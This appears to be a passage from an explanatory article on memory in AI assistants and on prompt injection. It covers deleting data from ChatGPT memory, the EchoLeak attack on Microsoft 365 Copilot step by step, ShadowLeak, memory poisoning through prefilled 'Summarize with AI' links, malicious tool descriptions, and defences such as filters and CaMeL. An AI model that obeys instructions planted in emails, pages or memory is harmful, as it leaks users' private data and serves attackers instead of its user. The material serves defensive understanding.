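*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) makes a similar distinction, and tests whether a model can tell when to use a memory, limit its influence, update it or leave it out. Better search solves only part of this problem. An entry about antibiotics is relevant to a question about an infection, so search should return it, but the model still has to decide how much it should affect the answer.

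ChatGPT's memory can also affect what the model reads. OpenAI's help page says that ChatGPT may use details such as a user's location or diet to write a web search query. If it uses an outdated city to search for restaurants, the results will be for the wrong place, but the links below the answer will still look sound.

### Deleting a fact

Suppose Ana told ChatGPT in March that she was looking for a new job, and now wants that information removed. Deleting the chat is not enough if ChatGPT also saved the fact as a separate memory. OpenAI has said this since 2024, including on its current help page.

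Deleting only the saved memory isn't enough either. The chat is still in her history, and the system can draw on it again. The help page tells users to remove the information from every place where it appears, which in Ana's case could mean

1. the saved memory, if there is one
2. the memory summary
3. every chat that mentions the job search, including archived ones
4. her CV, if she uploaded it to ChatGPT's file library
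5. connected apps such as Gmail, if they contain her applications.

"Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up, but it doesn't delete the source. "Delete and turn off memory" removes the information shown in the summary but not past chats, so if Ana turns memory on again later, ChatGPT may derive the same fact from those chats.

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately and that OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with some exceptions. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.

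Deletion from an external store works best when each fact has its own entry with a known source. Dreaming combines many chats into one profile. Neither the summary nor the list of sources is complete, so Ana can't use them to confirm that everything about the job search is gone.

For personal accounts, OpenAI may also use chats and memories to train its models unless the user has turned off the setting "Improve the model for everyone". Deleting an entry later doesn't undo that training.

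Keeping a fact out of memory is easier than removing it later. A temporary chat doesn't create or update memories, though OpenAI may keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days. Before starting one, the user can choose whether ChatGPT may use existing memories in it. If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary chat, and ChatGPT can draw on it for memory.

Ana could also phrase her questions to reveal less, and Dash and colleagues built a tool that does this automatically. It would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They tested two versions on about 36 questions, and GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the rewritten questions to be less revealing than the originals. This works for general advice, but a question about her own diet or medicines needs the details the tool would remove.

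## EchoLeak: instructions hidden in retrieved text

Adding text to the prompt lets a model use Ana's orders, her company's files and saved notes about her, but it also lets whoever wrote that text influence the model. If Ana asks for a summary of a document that contains an instruction, the model may follow the instruction, even though she only wanted a summary. This is called prompt injection, and it happens when a model treats text from an outside source as an instruction instead of as data.

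### One sequence of tokens

Suppose Ana asks her company's assistant when travel claims are due. The model computes its answer from

p(next token | developer's instructions ‖ memory entries ‖ Ana's question ‖ retrieved documents; weights)

where ‖ again means that one text follows another. Special markers separate the parts, and training makes a model more likely to follow the developer and the user than a document. But the markers are tokens too, and the same attention layers process the whole sequence. Nothing in the architecture stops a sentence in a document from changing what the model does.

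Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers solved it by sending the query and the user's input separately. The database then only compares whatever Ana types as her order number with the stored numbers. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent fix, because for them "there is only ever 'next token'". The NCSC published the article in December 2025.

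### From an email to a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. It answers questions using emails and files that its user has permission to open. Researchers at the company Aim Security found a flaw in it, which they called EchoLeak, and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, and SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describe how an attack would work:

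1. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business but contains instructions for Copilot. The employee doesn't have to open it.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about a subject that the email mentions, such as the rules on leave.
3. The search finds the email, and the host application puts it in the prompt along with internal information.
4. The model follows the instructions and writes confidential details into its answer, in a form that makes the employee's app contact an outside server.
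5. The owner of that server reads the details from the request.

Copilot had a filter for injected instructions and limits on outgoing links, but Aim found a way past each of them. Permission checks didn't help either, because the employee was allowed to see every file involved and the outsider never opened any of them.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection that could steal data from a product in everyday use, but Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The attack stood out because the employee didn't have to click on anything.

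The flaw's official record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), contains two severity scores on a scale up to 10. Microsoft rated it 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high):

Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3
US database: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft and the US database agree on the 3.9, which measures how easy the flaw is to exploit, but disagree about the impact. Microsoft judged that an attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component, which adds the factor of 1.08, and that it could slightly affect data integrity. The US database counted only the loss of confidentiality.

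According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Microsoft tried a first fix in April 2025 but found related problems in May. Microsoft made the final repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, considered five months a very long time for such a repair.

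There is no sign that anyone used EchoLeak against a customer. Microsoft told Fortune that its customers were unaffected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none". Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that he had no evidence that customers had been targeted, although Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk.

The repair closed one route, but researchers have found others. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes another flaw in the same product, now repaired, that could disclose information. In August 2026, Microsoft fixed a third flaw, found by the security company Varonis, that attackers could exploit through a specially made link (summarised in OECD, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, 2026).

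Other companies' products have the same weakness. In a case called ShadowLeak, an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research look for sensitive data in a user's Gmail and send it out. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this worked every time in the researchers' tests. The request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own network might not have seen it.

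Attackers have also begun to try such methods outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers fraudulent emails written to deceive both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

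### Planted memories

An email with hidden instructions affects an answer only when the search retrieves it, but a memory entry can affect many later chats. An attacker who gets one sentence into the memory store may therefore need to succeed only once. Entries normally come from what the user says, but they can also come from outside text.

Microsoft (2026) found companies using this method for advertising. Its researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts meant to influence assistants' memories. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. Most of the links were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI".

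Suppose Ana clicks such a button on a travel blog. It opens her assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the blog as a trusted source. She reads the summary and forgets about it. Two months later, she asks which travel insurance to buy. The host application adds the saved entry to the prompt, and the model recommends whatever the blog recommends.

Ignoring every instruction in documents would help a model against EchoLeak but not against this attack, because the instruction arrives as Ana's own message. The host application could prevent the attack by showing her the filled-in text before sending it, or by asking her before it saves anything.

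Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many entries were saved to an assistant's memory. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. All 31 companies were real businesses, but free software for making the buttons is easy to find, and a criminal could use it to plant worse advice.

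Microsoft advises users to look through their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, but planted memories can be hard to spot. In Dash and colleagues' study, ChatGPT had saved most entries without being asked, so a user may not find an unfamiliar one suspicious. ChatGPT's newer memory shows only a summary, which may leave out the planted sentence.

### Malicious tool descriptions

A tool's description is also outside text if it comes from somebody else's Model Context Protocol server. A malicious server operator could put an instruction in the description of a harmless-looking tool. Because all the descriptions share one prompt, the model might follow that instruction when using a different server's tool. Authorization doesn't prevent this, because it controls what each server's tools may access, not what their descriptions contain. A host can show users the full descriptions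 and ask for approval again if one changes, but few users will read a hundred descriptions.

### Training models to ignore instructions in data

Companies train their models on examples of injected text to make them less likely to obey it. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. A single attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

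The number of attempts matters because emails cost almost nothing to send. If the 0.2% rate held in practice, an attacker who sent one email to each of 10,000 users could expect about 20 successes. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt had had the same independent chance, a hundred would have succeeded

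1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

of the time. So the model resisted some attacks however often they were repeated, but repetition still helped the attacker a great deal.

Results also depend on the test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol was the most resistant of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the least, with an attack success rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in outside content reversed the order, with average attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for Luna (TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026)).

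AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, measures both usefulness and safety. It has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, chat, banking and travel, and plants instructions in the data the agent reads. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed about 80% of tasks under attack, while only 1.9% of attacks succeeded. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested the same model on tasks that require the agent to change its plans partway through. The model completed 53.4% of those tasks, and 9.0% of attacks succeeded.

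### Filters

A filter is a separate program or model that looks for injected instructions before the main model acts on them. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a programming agent, such safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 7.03% to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat. Training later achieved a larger reduction in a different Anthropic test without safeguards, from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios.

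Filters also stop harmless work. In a small AgentDojo test, *CT0* (2026) found that one filter cut successful attacks from 16 of 64 to 4, but also cut the ordinary tasks the agent completed from 23 of 32 to 13. With another filter, only 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. The loss of usefulness therefore depends heavily on the filter and can't be judged from the attack rate alone.

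Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* notes that a small filter model may miss an instruction that the more capable main model understands, while a filter as capable as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

Another approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage. Willison's rule is that data theft becomes possible when a system combines three things, which he calls the "lethal trifecta":

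- access to private data
- exposure to text from untrusted sources
- a way to send data out.

Copilot had all three, and removing any one would have stopped EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's prompts in some situations. An employee who uses such an option is safer but may get no answer to a question about a supplier's email. Blocking the outgoing channel is less disruptive in a product like Copilot, where the user mainly needs text. But a research agent such as ChatGPT's has to visit web pages, and any address it opens can carry data out.

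Asking the user to confirm an action works well for payments and emails, as long as the user reads the request. It wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot only displayed an answer, which users don't expect to have to approve.

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs. David C recommends a strict version: a model that processes someone's text should have no more access than that person should have. Under this rule, Ana's assistant would lose access to her files and outgoing mail when it reads an email from a stranger. According to The Record, someone who made one such proposal admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

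*The Same Zero* (2026) shows how much a defence can reduce an agent's usefulness. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an undefended agent completed 86.6% of its work, and 4.3% of the attacks succeeded. A tool filter, which lets the agent use only the tools that the task seems to need, stopped all 576 attacks, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its work. With the paper's own defence, the agent completed 79.7%, and three attacks succeeded. All three attacks changed the user's password, so even a success rate of 0.5% can include serious harm.

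### Planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, proposed a more thorough separation in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their system, CaMeL, one model plans the actions without seeing any untrusted text. Suppose Ana writes, "Send Ben the delivery date from the shop's latest email." The planning model reads only this request and writes a short program, roughly like this:

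```python
mail = latest_email(sender="shop")
date = extract(mail, "delivery date")
send_email(to=contact("Ben"), body=date)
```

A second model, which can't call any tools, reads the email and carries out the "extract" step. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks this record against a set of rules, for example that data from Ana's private mail may go only to people she has named.

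If the email contains an instruction to forward her bank statements, the second model may try to follow it, but it can only return a value for the date, and the program has no step that opens bank statements. Ben could still receive a false date from the email, because CaMeL protects the choice of actions but can't guarantee that the text is true.

A good test result doesn't provide such a guarantee. *The Same Zero* calculates that when none of 576 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.7%. A new kind of attack could also succeed more often. CaMeL's protection follows from the program's structure, so it doesn't depend on how the attacker words the email, but it does depend on correct rules and software. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and some of its features make it hard to prove where information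 can flow.

*Kairos* (2026) used AgentDojo to compare CaMeL with two other systems that check tool calls. The figures are averages over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks for one of the models tested.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| Kairos | 1.3% | 84.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.4% | 40.4% |

In another test, *SecureClaw* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. Both papers promote a competing product, and *SecureClaw* ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have caused some tasks to fail. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reported a similar completion rate, 18 of 48 tasks, with CaMeL's rules switched on. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also found a substantial drop in task completion, though the drop was smaller for the strongest models, so better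 planning models may recover part of it.

Part of the loss comes from the tasks themselves. If Ana writes, "Do what my manager's email asks," the task is to follow instructions in outside text, and no model can plan the steps without reading the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* proposes letting the user or developer explicitly approve such a flow of information. Its system, which allows this, completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL, but some additional attacks succeeded.

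### Whether the problem can be solved

David C thinks it very possible that developers will never fully eliminate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection. OpenAI admitted something similar in December 2025, according to The Decoder. Schneier calls prevention impossible in the general case, though he sees great progress in specific cases. None of them offers a proof that covers every architecture, and a future model might process instructions and data separately. The evidence supports their view for current models, since even the best-trained ones still sometimes fail.

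The case for CaMeL still holds. Debenedetti and colleagues leave the model as easy to mislead as before and put the guarantee in the software around it. David C himself recommends safeguards like this, which don't rely on a model's judgement, and cites their paper as one of the first major publications on the subject. Where these safeguards apply, they can rule out whole classes of harmful action. But when Ana asks an assistant to act on her manager's email, somebody has to decide how far to trust that email, and the software can only enforce that decision. David C says that systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.
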